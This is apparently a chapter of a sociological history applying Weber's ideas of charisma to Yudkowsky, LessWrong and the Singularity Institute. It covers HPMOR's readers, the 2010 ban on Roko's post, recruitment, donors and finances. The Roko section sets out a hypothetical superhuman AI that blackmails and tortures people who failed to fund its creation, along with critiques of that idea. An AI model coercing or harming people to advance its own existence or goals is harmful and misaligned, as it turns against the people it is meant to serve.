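Vice asked in a 2015 headline whether Yudkowsky was "spearheading the new Dianetics", after the therapy system that the science fiction writer L. Ron Hubbard developed into Scientology. Ayn Rand is a closer match, because Hubbard set out Dianetics in a manual, while Rand's novels *The Fountainhead* (1943) and *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) drew readers to Objectivism, her philosophy of reason and self-interest. Nathaniel Branden first wrote to her as a student who admired *The Fountainhead*. In 1958 he started a lecture business that taught her ideas to other readers, much as CFAR later taught courses to readers of HPMOR. Rand and Yudkowsky both praised reason, had little respect for academic opinion and attracted clever young people.

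HPMOR resembles *Atlas Shrugged* less closely in how it presents its author's beliefs. Near the end of Rand's novel, the hero, John Galt, explains her philosophy in a radio speech of about 60 pages, which makes her conclusions about politics and morality unmistakable. A reader who skipped the notes to HPMOR could finish it without learning that Yudkowsky feared superhuman AI. Galt also makes no serious mistakes, while Harry makes some that readers are meant to spot. Rand offered herself as an example too, writing in an afterword to *Atlas Shrugged* that she had always lived by the philosophy in her novels.

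Rand's admirers and HPMOR's readers differed most in their sense of duty to the author. When Rand broke with Branden in 1968, several of her closest associates publicly repudiated him, and many of her admirers felt obliged to take sides. HPMOR's readers faced nothing comparable, and they criticized the book at length on LessWrong itself. Some thought Yudkowsky had treated Hermione worse than Rowling had.

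Readers who worry about cults will think of Ayn Rand, but Edward Bellamy is also a useful comparison. His novel *Looking Backward* (1888) describes a socialist America in the year 2000, and within a few years its readers had formed more than 150 clubs to bring that society about. Bellamy was a shy journalist who had not planned a movement, and most club members never dealt with him. Fiction can thus recruit people for a program without attaching them to its author.

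### Attachment to the ideas or to the author

According to the fan encyclopedia Fanlore, Yudkowsky published on FanFiction.Net under the name "Less Wrong", so many people enjoyed the early chapters without knowing who he was. Their enjoyment cannot have come from his reputation. The lessons about reasoning are plainly separable from his authority, because Wason and Tetlock had discovered the effects that Harry explains, and a reader can repeat the number game on a friend. One parent wrote to Yudkowsky that their 12-year-old son, who used to hate math, was now asking for an explanation of Bayes's rule.

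Readers also suggested improvements to the lessons. The LessWrong post *A simpler way to think about positive test bias* argues that Yudkowsky made chapter 8 needlessly confusing. It suggests simply asking whether a guess is too narrow, then testing cases outside it. A commenter replied that this might seem easy only to someone who had already absorbed the original essay. The poster conceded part of the point but maintained that Yudkowsky sometimes makes things sound more complicated than they are.

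The novel gives almost no argument that superhuman AI is dangerous, so readers who liked the story and came to fear AI needed something else to persuade them. They may have read Yudkowsky's essays and judged them for themselves, or they may have trusted him about AI because the novel had led them to trust him. In 2012 James Miller, an economist who had donated to the Singularity Institute, described the novel as an excellent marketing strategy for an apocalyptic message that sounded like pseudoscience. He thought it "profoundly arrogant" to assume that people would agree with Yudkowsky once they became more rational, but he believed the assumption was correct.

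About fifteen years after the first chapter appeared, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten looked back on the novel as a triumph. He recalled that he and others had gently questioned whether Yudkowsky should spend his time on fan fiction when almost nobody else was working full-time on AI risk. He now thought the novel had proved them completely wrong. He still met MIT students working on AI safety who publicly credited their advisers but admitted privately that "it was the fanfic". For this admirer, at least, successful recruiting had become a kind of proof of Yudkowsky's judgment. The students' embarrassment counts against this view, since disciples are usually proud to name their master. They may have owed their interest in the subject to Yudkowsky, but they didn't expect his name to persuade anyone else.

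## The deleted post of July 2010

In July 2010, five months after the first chapter of his novel appeared, Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post by a member called Roko. He told the site's members to stop discussing its subject and kept the ban in force for years. This was an order, unlike his requests to the novel's readers for donations, votes and volunteers, which they could ignore. It is the clearest test of COMMAND in the period, because he gave the order in public and could enforce only part of it.

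### A threat from the future

Roko was a prolific and respected member and an intern at the Singularity Institute. On 22 July he wrote about people who want to give everything they can to preventing human extinction and feel guilty about neglecting those they love. The next day he posted a sequel, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Its most notorious passage combined Yudkowsky's ideas about rational choice with his 2004 proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

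The ideas about choice concern the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in LessWrong's wiki article *Roko's basilisk*, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so under standard theory a player should defect. But if the other player is an exact copy who is bound to make the same choice, the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless decision theory" under which an agent takes such correlations into account even when neither choice causes the other.

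The players need not live at the same time. Suppose Alice knows exactly how Bob, who is not yet born, will make decisions, and knows that he will do things she hates unless she leaves him a large sum of money. His threat can then influence her before he exists. If Bob reasoned in the standard way, he would not carry out the threat, because punishing Alice could no longer change what she had done. Alice would know this and keep her money. Roko thought Bob might carry out the threat if he followed Yudkowsky's theory.

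Roko replaced Bob with a superhuman AI, the benevolent one that the institute hoped to build. Such an AI could save people who now die every day, so it would want people in the past to have created it sooner. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing those who knew about the danger of extinction but "didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing it. People who had never heard of the danger would be safe. Those who had thought about the punishment would be the most likely targets, since the threat could influence them. Roko added that someone at the institute had already had terrible nightmares about this.

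He also offered an escape that depended on the many-worlds interpretation, which Yudkowsky had defended in the Sequences. If a person buys a lottery ticket and firmly commits to donating the winnings, some version of him will win and pay the debt. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered, "sure".

Roko meant this as a criticism of Yudkowsky's design. One commenter objected that threats of torture would bring the institute a mob with pitchforks rather than donations, and Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted the institute to choose a goal for its AI that ruled out punishing people who were trying to help. Other members rejected his reasoning, mainly because an AI that already existed would gain nothing by spending resources on torture.

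### The order

Yudkowsky replied, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capital letters, he told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He thought the right policy was to accept beneficial trades with distant minds and ignore their threats. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about the blackmailers knew enough to be in danger, and he wasn't sure that he did either. He said he was banning the post to prevent nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail.

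RationalWiki, a website hostile to LessWrong, records the chronology in its article *Roko's basilisk*. Within four hours Yudkowsky had deleted the post and the whole discussion. He left a notice saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and that this was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false. He wrote, "Please discontinue all further discussion of the banned topic," and warned that he would ban any comments on it.

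Yudkowsky could delete the post without anyone's obedience because he ran the site, as he had run SL4 when he banned Richard Loosemore in 2006. His instruction to stop discussing the topic was a command in Weber's sense, but on LessWrong he could enforce it by deleting comments. No administrator could enforce the instruction not to think about blackmailers, or keep members quiet on other websites and in conversation, so we can distinguish his personal authority from his control of the server only in those cases.

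LessWrong's ban lasted a little over five years, until October 2015. Moderators removed new discussions from time to time, leaving pages dotted with the words "comment deleted". About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread where people could discuss the subject freely, and he took part in it.

### What Yudkowsky believed

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki about an idea so horrible that LessWrong's leaders had to suppress it, commenting, "Yes they really do believe that." David Auerbach gave a more careful version in *Slate* in 2014. He wrote that Yudkowsky censored the idea because he considered it dangerous, not because he thought such an AI would ever exist. But Auerbach claimed that at least some members accepted all the premises that made the idea frightening.

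Yudkowsky gave his own account in Reddit comments that the wiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes at length. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about the benevolent AI. He was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured "had promptly posted it to the public Internet". Yudkowsky feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because he thought nobody could benefit from learning about any of the variants. He admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and had failed to make clear that yelling did not mean agreeing.

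He compared the episode to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which vandals paint a mind-destroying image called a basilisk on walls and decent people try to remove it. A LessWrong member had noted the resemblance in a comment on the original post, and another coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

Yudkowsky's 2010 comments support part of this account. He already doubted that anyone knew enough to put themselves in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things", and his notice described the issues only as "hopefully" untrue, so he was not certain that every version of the idea was harmless. The critics were right that he thought something like Roko's argument might hurt people, although he did not accept the argument itself, as they believed.

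Yudkowsky treated Roko as guilty of bad conduct as well as bad reasoning, which is the attitude that DUTY is meant to detect. But the conduct he objected to was publishing something Roko himself believed to be harmful. He did not reproach Roko for criticizing the institute's central design in the same post.

In 2014 Yudkowsky explained why he thought the basilisk failed. A blackmailing AI would prefer people to believe its threat without having to carry it out. To rule out a bluff, the victim would need very detailed knowledge of the AI, and he thought nobody on Earth had it, himself included. He said he was withholding other objections in case the ones he had given were flawed.

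The ban on Roko's post was at odds with Yudkowsky's 2007 argument that a reader who fully understands an argument has little further need of the expert's opinion. It removed the post and the replies to it from LessWrong, but left Yudkowsky's verdict that Roko's argument was dangerous. Members who hadn't read the post before it was removed couldn't check that verdict for themselves, and could only guess or defer to him.

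### The fame of a forbidden idea

The ban failed to contain the idea. RationalWiki, which made fun of Yudkowsky, expanded its paragraph into an article that was the main public source on the affair for several years. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the site's editors wrote the article because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help with an idea that LessWrong refused to discuss. Yudkowsky was trying to protect anxious readers, but the comments he deleted contained many refutations, which were the arguments most likely to calm them.

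By 2014 the basilisk had appeared in *Slate* and the web comic *xkcd*. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* introduced it to readers who may never have heard of LessWrong and mentioned Yudkowsky's displeasure. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, describes it as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong or tech geeks in general, and its author couldn't tell how seriously anyone had taken it.

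In a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong, 1,606 respondents answered a question about whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of these, 142 (8.8 percent) said yes, and another 189 (11.8 percent) said yes, but only because they worried about everything. The other 79.4 percent said no. The respondents were volunteers, and many may have first heard of the idea because of the ban, so these figures cannot show how many people were frightened in July 2010.

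### Fear of a machine

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the episode as a case of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in activities that the participants consider secular. She traces the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments. The title refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that it is prudent to live as a believer because the possible reward is infinite. Singler also examines people's expectation that the Singularity will be a being with its own aims. She finds a tension between LessWrong's open contempt for religion and its members' return to religious themes.

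Singler returned to the case in ethnographic work that compared LessWrong with a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging. She joined the discussions at the conference, where about 60 people were active, but online she mostly read without posting. She called her approach an "anthropology of anxiety", which meant recording incidents of fear, the forms they took and the cultural influences behind them.

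Singler used the conference speakers, who expected technology to end suffering, as an example of existential hope, and LessWrong's reaction to Roko as an example of existential despair. Some LessWrong members had recognized Roko's argument from Sunday school, where they had learned about a God who punishes sinners. She adapted the anthropologist Mary Douglas's description of dirt as matter out of place to suggest that people find AI frightening partly because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they don't expect one. She concluded that people also use apocalyptic stories about AI to pass moral judgment on the present and call others to action.

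Her work is better evidence about belief than about authority, because the being that threatens, judges and demands sacrifice in her material is an imaginary machine. Someone could be terrified of it without respecting Yudkowsky, who had told people to ignore such threats. A loyal admirer could also have kept quiet because Yudkowsky asked him to, even if he found the argument absurd.

Singler's main evidence of distress at the time is the phrase "actual psychological damage", which comes from the man who was justifying the ban. Roko's later regrets and the emails to RationalWiki make it credible that some people suffered. But nobody can learn from reading a forum why its silent members were silent. Like most outsiders, Singler also described the basilisk as a reason to work toward the AI, although Roko had concluded that nobody should build an AI that would behave this way.

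### Who obeyed

If Yudkowsky had held charismatic authority over LessWrong, even members who thought the post harmless would have kept quiet about it everywhere because he said so. They would have destroyed their copies and treated anyone who kept one as disloyal.

Some comments written soon after the deletion come fairly close to this. Yudkowsky had called the post dangerous, and one member, who seems to have seen the original thread, was "willing to take his word for it" because Yudkowsky knew much more about AI. Another begged people to stop reading the thread, writing "Trust me on this", and listed others who agreed, including Roko. Someone else complained that those who had seen the original refused to share it.

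A commenter contrasted this silence with what happened at Digg, a site for sharing news links. In 2007 Digg removed posts containing a secret key for decrypting films, and its users responded by posting the key all over the site. The commenter inferred that the LessWrong members who had read Roko's post agreed that it was dangerous. At least one of them said so and gave his own assessment of the risks. Members who kept quiet to protect others were acting on their own judgment, even if an administrator had also told them to keep quiet.

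The member who took Yudkowsky's word is a harder case. He deferred on whether the post was dangerous, then kept quiet, as most decent people would if it was. This was not obedience in Weber's sense, since he would presumably have spoken freely if he had thought the post safe. But he placed a lot of trust in a self-taught researcher on a subject where nobody had a track record.

In 2012, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a journalist who wrote about rationalists in New York found them still reluctant to mention the idea, even in conversation. They may have wanted to protect her or respect the ban, or they may just have been embarrassed.

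Other members defied Yudkowsky openly. One announced that he had a backup of every deleted post, demanded that Roko's be restored, and wondered whether Yudkowsky and his movement "might be the bigger risk" than a hostile AI. Someone else who thought the deletion was wrong told him he was exaggerating. He later conceded that his "bigger risk" remark was nonsense meant to provoke a response.

One protest came from waitingforgodel, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (December 2010). He had vowed to increase the risk of human extinction by 0.0001 percent each time Yudkowsky censored a post or comment. With nearly seven billion people alive, that is an average of about 7,000 deaths per deletion. He planned to do this by emailing or telephoning American conservatives about a law that he expected them to like and thought would make a hostile AI more likely. When Yudkowsky deleted something that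 December, waitingforgodel announced that he had carried out his threat. He had also written software to detect deletions and was planning a website to display the deleted material.

This was blackmail, which Yudkowsky had just told everyone to ignore, and he did not give in. Karma is LessWrong's score of votes, so the title shows how members received the protest. Members had good reason to dislike the protest whatever they thought of Yudkowsky, since they wanted to reduce the risk of extinction. But waitingforgodel said he would keep posting under the same name, only less often because answering more than 100 comments had taken so much time. The institute also lost some goodwill over the ban. In September he had written that its staff had gone from "nerdy-but-fun" to "scary-cult-like-weirdos" in his eyes, and that he might stop helping them.

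Roko deleted all his posts and comments and left. He came back briefly in December to say he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas" and had never found the link that first led him to transhumanism. He put the chance of serious harm to himself at about 1 in 500. He expressed no regret about having displeased Yudkowsky. In 2020 he wrote that the basilisk fails for the same reason as Pascal's wager, because one can imagine other gods, or other AIs, that would punish the opposite behavior.

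Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake", though he continued to delete comments about it. One member found out only by chance that one of their comments had disappeared. They asked for "precise censorship" and said they would rather have been told which parts to take out. They were willing to follow the rule but objected to how Yudkowsky enforced it, a common kind of complaint on any moderated forum.

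## Readers who became staff, donors and writers

Readers could obey Yudkowsky's ban on Roko's post with little effort. Nobody ordered other readers to move to California, take jobs at the Singularity Institute or give it large sums, but some did. Their careers and donations are the best evidence on the tests CALLING (how a leader finds helpers) and GIFTS OF MONEY (how he covers his expenses).

### From blogger to director in nine months

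Luke Muehlhauser grew up in a fundamentalist Christian family, became an atheist and taught himself philosophy and cognitive science. He read the Sequences, wrote about them on his blog, Common Sense Atheism (RationalWiki, *Luke Muehlhauser*), and began posting prolifically on LessWrong. In March 2011 he published a post advising the institute on how to publish in mainstream journals.

In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled thinking he "wasn't special enough" to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow. Louie Helm, a volunteer at the institute, had to talk him into it over Skype. Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area in April. As an intern, he spent more than a hundred hours working with the staff on their first strategic plan and helped run a week-long rationality minicamp.

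In the summer of 2011, Yudkowsky asked LessWrong's readers to pay for a permanent job for Muehlhauser, whose username gave the appeal its title, *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI*. Yudkowsky wrote that the institute badly needed someone besides himself who could write about cognitive science, and he suggested that donors put "Yay for Luke!" on their checks. One commenter called Muehlhauser "a genuine modern day renaissance man". Another gave $1,000 sooner than planned because Yudkowsky had promised to release a chapter of HPMOR early if the fund drive reached $50,000.

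The institute hired Muehlhauser as a researcher at the end of the summer. He was its executive director by 10 December, when he posted the Q&A on LessWrong as lukeprog.

Parts of this story fit CALLING closely. Helm sought out a man who doubted that he was good enough, and the institute promoted him regardless of seniority. When a LessWrong member asked whether it would look bad to have a director who had recently been an intern, Muehlhauser replied that the institute had no "pay your dues" requirement. He also appealed to mathematicians and computer scientists with the words "Singularity Institute needs heroes", and admitted that this sounded corny.

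Readers could judge Muehlhauser's abilities from his posts, and he worked as an intern for months before the institute gave him a salaried job. Helm and the researcher Carl Shulman, hired at the same time, had also volunteered first, and Shulman had already written papers on AI. Small charities often hire this way. Muehlhauser was indifferent to doctorates but wanted highly skilled recruits, ideally people like Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians.

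Readers also questioned the new recruit's achievements. Yudkowsky's appeal had described the minicamp as "highly successful", and a member called SilasBarta asked how anyone could tell. According to one commenter, he had to ask three times to get an answer. In the comments on *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI*, an organizer explained that the 25 participants had completed a long survey about their lives, as had a comparison group of applicants who failed the final screening. Both groups would repeat it after a year. Another member objected that any later difference might simply reflect whom the organizers had picked. Muehlhauser told SilasBarta that his skepticism was warranted and that he needn't take anyone's word for it. The appeal now calls the minicamp "well-received".

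### What the new director changed

The institute needed better administration. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), Brandon Reinhart's study of its tax filings, notes that it had reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009 and that its reserves could not cover a year of spending. Reinhart was a LessWrong reader who had never donated and was deciding whether he should. He expected to find that the institute was losing money, but found that it usually ran a surplus, and he advised it to save more. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits him with $50,050 in total, including any matching funds.

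The table shows the institute's later finances in thousands of dollars, using the filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Program income came mostly from the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that sold tickets and sponsorships.

| Year | Donations | Program income | Executive pay | Other wages | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 756 | 159 | 201 | 0 | 440 |
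| 2011 | 664 | 282 | 294 | 27 | 430 |
| 2012 | 1,006 | 295 | 240 | 189 | 752 |
| 2013 | 1,329 | 1 | 221 | 80 | 1,778 |
| 2014 | 1,238 | 7 | 185 | 254 | 2,186 |

At the end of 2011 the institute had enough net assets to pay for about five months at that year's rate of spending. Three years later it had enough for more than two years. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser with turning the organization around, and even RationalWiki repeated a similar judgment. He can't take credit for all of the growth, because asset sales brought in about $700,000 in 2012 and 2013, and large donors were matching other people's gifts.

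He also narrowed the institute's work. The strategic plan called for moving the rationality training to a separate organization, which became CFAR. After the 2012 conference, the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a company that ran courses on new technology. The institute was now more professional but also more dependent on donations, because it had sold the only business that brought it regular income.

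He changed his mind about publishing in journals. In March 2011 he had argued that papers in mainstream journals would impress donors, make the institute more credible, save it from answering the same questions repeatedly and help other researchers to contribute. In April, after moving to the Bay Area, he wrote a post giving reasons not to publish in them. He argued that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts than read most journals, and that much of the work on a journal article goes into revisions after the main ideas are on paper. Reviewers also disliked strange topics, and publication took four months to two years. He thought 30 to 40 papers were waiting for someone to write them up, mostly as working papers.

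Muehlhauser, a convert, gave up his main objection within weeks of joining the group and may have been deferring to it. He did give reasons that an outsider could check, and the delays in journal publishing were real. But these reasons concerned the drawbacks of journals and left his earlier points about their benefits largely unanswered. The policy also meant that most of the institute's work would still reach readers without peer review.

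Weber expected a leader's disciples to begin the routinization of his charisma, partly because they want secure positions. Muehlhauser's career fits this sequence fairly well. His recruitment had some charismatic features, and his directorship was devoted to plans, budgets and staff. The office soon had some standing of its own. The World Economic Forum listed him as "Executive Director, Machine Intelligence Research Institute" among the members of its council on AI and robotics. When Muehlhauser left for GiveWell in 2015, the programmer Nate Soares took over. Soares earned $70,000 in 2016, close to the $67,000 Muehlhauser had earned in 2014.

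Yudkowsky earned $103,120 in 2014, one and a half times what the director earned, although he was formally a researcher on the director's staff. He also sat on the board. The person in charge usually earns more than their staff, so routinization had not reduced Yudkowsky, the founder, to an ordinary employee.

### Tallinn looks for a bug

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped found Skype, first came across the argument about AI in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself might use each improvement to make the next, until people could no longer switch it off. At Effective Altruism Global (2018), Tallinn said that the statistician I. J. Good had formulated the idea in 1965, but that Yudkowsky had put it very clearly. He said he judged arguments as he would a computer program, by looking for a bug, and assigned the conclusion some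 probability if he found none.

According to the institute's staff, Tallinn also spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for people who might have a good rebuttal (Karnofsky, 2011). He didn't find a rebuttal, and he became a donor. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, telephoned Tallinn that May while deciding what to think of the institute.

In the edited transcript by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn, a donor to the institute, admitted that he knew little about its research and valued it mainly for pointing out the danger from AI. He put the probability of human death in an AI disaster at 10 percent or more, and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who would support any serious search for a cure. He also wanted the institute to work on practical tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving AI.

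Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He suspected that concepts such as "friendly AI" were so vague that they might not apply to whatever people eventually built. His objection points to a weakness in Tallinn's method, because an argument can be free of logical errors and still be about a situation that never arises. Tallinn replied that the institute's work might be irrelevant but that the stakes were too high to assume so.

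Tallinn's belief in the danger is a clear case of intellectual influence, since he read an argument, tested it, and asked others to test it. His confidence in the staff rested more on personal impressions. He vouched for their intelligence based on his conversations with them and his own experience as a programmer. He also quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had urged colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

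In 2018 Tallinn said he had used his reputation to get a hearing for arguments whose authors lacked a reputation of their own. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price had heard the arguments about human extinction many times, but according to Tallinn, Price began to take them seriously when he met a practical software man who did. This is evidence on SEPARABILITY, since Price found the arguments more persuasive when Tallinn backed them, and so was partly deferring to a successful engineer.

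MIRI credits Tallinn with $1,631,447 up to April 2026, again including matching funds. By 2018 he had also supported between 10 and 20 organizations and projects, because he wanted many groups to try different approaches. His support for so many rival groups suggests that he was not a disciple of any one thinker.

### Thiel's money and Yudkowsky's salary

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, began giving earlier, while Tyler Emerson was the institute's executive director. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* records that he offered $100,000 in matching funds in February 2006 and joined the advisory board. In May 2007 he promised to match donations up to $200,000, half of a $400,000 matching fund. Reinhart's study of the filings lists $125,000 from Thiel for 2007.

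Live Forever Club also says Thiel believes a technological singularity is important and desirable. By 2006 Yudkowsky thought one would be a disaster unless someone solved Friendly AI first. Thiel could therefore have backed the institute at least as much out of enthusiasm for the future as out of fear of it. His reasons are harder to establish than Tallinn's, and so is how much, if at all, he personally trusted Yudkowsky.

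The institute relied heavily on Thiel's money. Its staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that it had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. His share was between a third and a half. MIRI puts the Thiel Foundation's total donations at $1,627,000, almost the same as Tallinn's.

The institute plainly received gifts of money, as it had since the Atkinses' founding support. Weber allowed for patronage on this scale, but it fits awkwardly with authority over the giver. Disciples who give up their possessions depend on their leader, whereas the institute depended on Thiel, who could have stopped paying at any time.

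Yudkowsky's income was too regular to fit Weber's ideal of pure charisma, in which the leader disdains steady pay. *SIAI—An Examination* reports that the institute supported him with research grants from 2002 to 2005. From 2006 it paid him a salary, which the staff put at $80,000 in early 2011. One filing gives about $95,000 for 2009, but Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had paid him for January 2010 a month early. Reinhart had guessed $70,000 and thought Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more as a software developer.

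The change from grants to a salary came five years before Muehlhauser arrived, so it was not one of his reforms. Donations funded the salary, as they do for many museum curators and medical researchers.

Life lower in the organization was closer to Weber's description. In February 2011 the researcher Anna Salamon had a salary of $36,000. The visiting fellows lived together and received room and board, and a few also received $1,500 a month. The staff told Karnofsky that the program brought in almost enough donations to cover its cost. Michael Vassar, the president, had a salary of $60,000. When he left later that year to start a medical company, he kept his title and gave up his salary. Muehlhauser said this was Vassar's own idea.

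### Benton House

Some recruits joined a household rather than a staff. One such household, Benton House, was meant to attract talented young rationalists. *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe*, a later post about communal housing, describes it as having about 20 people, many bunk beds and several cars that residents could borrow more or less at will.

Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he found the community. In Brennan's article on rationalist groups, he remembers his time in the house as "a big upswing in my mood". He would wake up tired and tell himself that the "lightcone", the community's slang for the whole future of the observable universe, depended on his getting up and learning to program. He also thought nobody could live like this forever, because "You burn out on it eventually."

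Blume's account resembles the inner reorientation through enthusiasm that Weber described, and the shared cars and bunk beds come close to the communal life of disciples. But the house had no leader, and Blume felt a duty to future people rather than to Yudkowsky. Former members of groups that turned out well, such as Benton House, told Brennan about scrambling some thirty eggs in a wok, learning to drive, and writing for LessWrong.

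Blume became a programmer, and MIRI credits him with $139,655 in donations. His story may be unusually happy, since he was recalling the house many years later and things had gone well for him. A former visiting fellow wrote in a comment on the 2011 fund appeal that he had also expected the experience to change his life. He said most of the effects faded within months, though he thought it had helped make him happier in the long run.

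### Recognition by vote

LessWrong's voting system helped writers other than Yudkowsky gain a following. Any registered member could vote a post or comment up or down, and the site displayed the upvotes minus the downvotes. Each vote also changed the author's karma, a running total. In these years, a vote on an essay in the main section moved the author's karma by ten points, and a vote on a comment moved it by one. Everyone's vote had the same weight, including Yudkowsky's. Members needed a little karma before they could publish an essay, and the site hid comments with very low scores.

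Scott Alexander, who wrote as Yvain, gained his standing by writing clear and often funny essays on psychology and argument. Gwern Branwen gained his with long, heavily referenced studies of subjects such as memory training. Reinhart examined the institute's filings because Gwern had suggested it in an essay about Girl Scout cookies. Alexander also donated to MIRI, which credits him with $45,500 under his legal name, Scott Siskind.

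Weber also described a more democratic form of charisma, in which the leader's position comes from the followers' recognition, which they no longer owe and can withdraw. Karma went further in this direction than an election does, because members voted on each contribution separately and their votes gave the author no right to command anyone.

A good reputation didn't protect members from downvotes. One of Gwern's comments in the discussion of Muehlhauser's Q&A has a score of -8. SilasBarta's demands for evidence about the minicamp earned many upvotes, although one reply had fallen to -2 when another member objected that nobody should punish a fair point. SilasBarta also told Muehlhauser that he didn't need to sign his answers "Cheers, Luke", which a commenter took to mean "you're not on Mount Olympus writing an epistle to the unwashed masses". The argument over the sign-off suggests that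 members didn't think they owed deference to a leader's new helper.

Readers voted for what they liked, which was only loosely related to what was true. They saw an author's name and the current score before voting, so earlier admiration could lead to more upvotes. Alexander and Gwern also wrote for people who had learned from Yudkowsky what a good essay looked like. Karma made recognition public and revocable, but it could not show whether voters had checked the argument.

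### The writers leave

The most successful writers had little need for a shared site. Han notes that within a few years of LessWrong's founding, its leading contributors, including Alexander, Muehlhauser and the researcher Katja Grace, had started their own blogs. Yudkowsky moved much of his casual writing to Facebook. LessWrong's own history page dates the end of the site's first era to 2014 and attributes it mainly to the departure of Yudkowsky and other top writers. Volunteers wrote that page a few years later and give no data to separate this cause from others, such as the general shift of discussion to social media.

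Weber's theory predicts trouble when a charismatic leader leaves a group that has not found a successor. But a magazine also declines when it loses its best columnists, so decline alone does not show that the readers were disciples. Where the readers went is more informative. If they had been attached mainly to Yudkowsky, they should have followed him or lost interest in the subject. Instead, many gathered around Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, which the history page describes as the community's largest single point of engagement. The page calls Alexander "arguably" the most influential remaining figurehead.

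Alexander had built his reputation in public over several years and held no office that Yudkowsky had passed to him. In 2016 he joked that "rationalism is the belief that Eliezer Yudkowsky is the rightful caliph", alluding to the dispute over who should succeed Muhammad. He took it back in the next line and described the community as a tribe that had found a rallying flag and then developed a culture. Han wrote in 2024 that Alexander had himself become "a father figure whose approval everyone craves". Admiration of that kind had evidently outlasted Yudkowsky's time at the center and shifted to Alexander, whose style and interests were different.

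The institute did much better than the forum over the same years. Its donations fell slightly in 2014 and rose to about $1.6 million in 2015, the year it changed directors. It had a salaried staff and a director whose job was to keep it running, while the forum had relied on unpaid writers for good essays. Yudkowsky had also stayed at the institute, so its stability doesn't show that it could have managed without him.

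In 2016 and 2017 members discussed how to revive LessWrong. One of them, Vaniver, became its "benevolent dictator for life", a joking title borrowed from open-source software. He authorized Oliver Habryka to form a team and build a new site.

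## GiveWell's critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012

People who worked for the Singularity Institute or donated to it had mostly judged it by its essays and the staff they met. Other readers wanted outside evidence that it deserved support. In June 2010, Holden Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, but that he was open to changing his mind and would attend its Singularity Summit that year. Over the next few months, three other people publicly challenged the institute.

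### Three challenges in 2010

In August 2010, a few weeks after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, a LessWrong member called multifoliaterose published *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. He was a graduate student in mathematics who had met many clever people and wished they would take the risk of human extinction more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe him. In multifoliaterose's view, people who don't believe a speaker's claims also think less of his cause, even if the claims are true.

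His main example was Yudkowsky's account of what would happen if a meteorite killed him. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take over responsibility for getting the planet through safely. Marcello Herreshoff's job would be "recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up", and Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could do it. This is a strong claim on GIFT, and the arrangement resembles the search for a successor who shows the right signs.

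multifoliaterose concluded that donations to the institute probably did more harm than good. He advised donors to withhold their money until the staff took more care over such statements. Carl Shulman agreed that the institute had put some people off, but thought its overall effect was positive. Vassar had corresponded with multifoliaterose, who understood him to mean that anyone deterred by such remarks was too irrational to be much use. If that was Vassar's view, he was treating rejection of the institute as a defect in the person who rejected it.

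Some commenters thought multifoliaterose had understated the problem, and one called the treatment of Roko a public relations disaster. Two others went through the sociologist Eileen Barker's list of cult characteristics and reached opposite verdicts. One said that many members could not follow the mathematics but trusted Yudkowsky's conclusions anyway. The other replied that most members had not signed up for cryonics, which Yudkowsky recommended, and that voters had welcomed disagreement about it.

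By October multifoliaterose considered his posts partly a failure. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* he advised people in an argument to frame their ideas with the other side's perspective in mind. In 2014 he added a note to the original post saying that his picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative and that his criticisms no longer applied.

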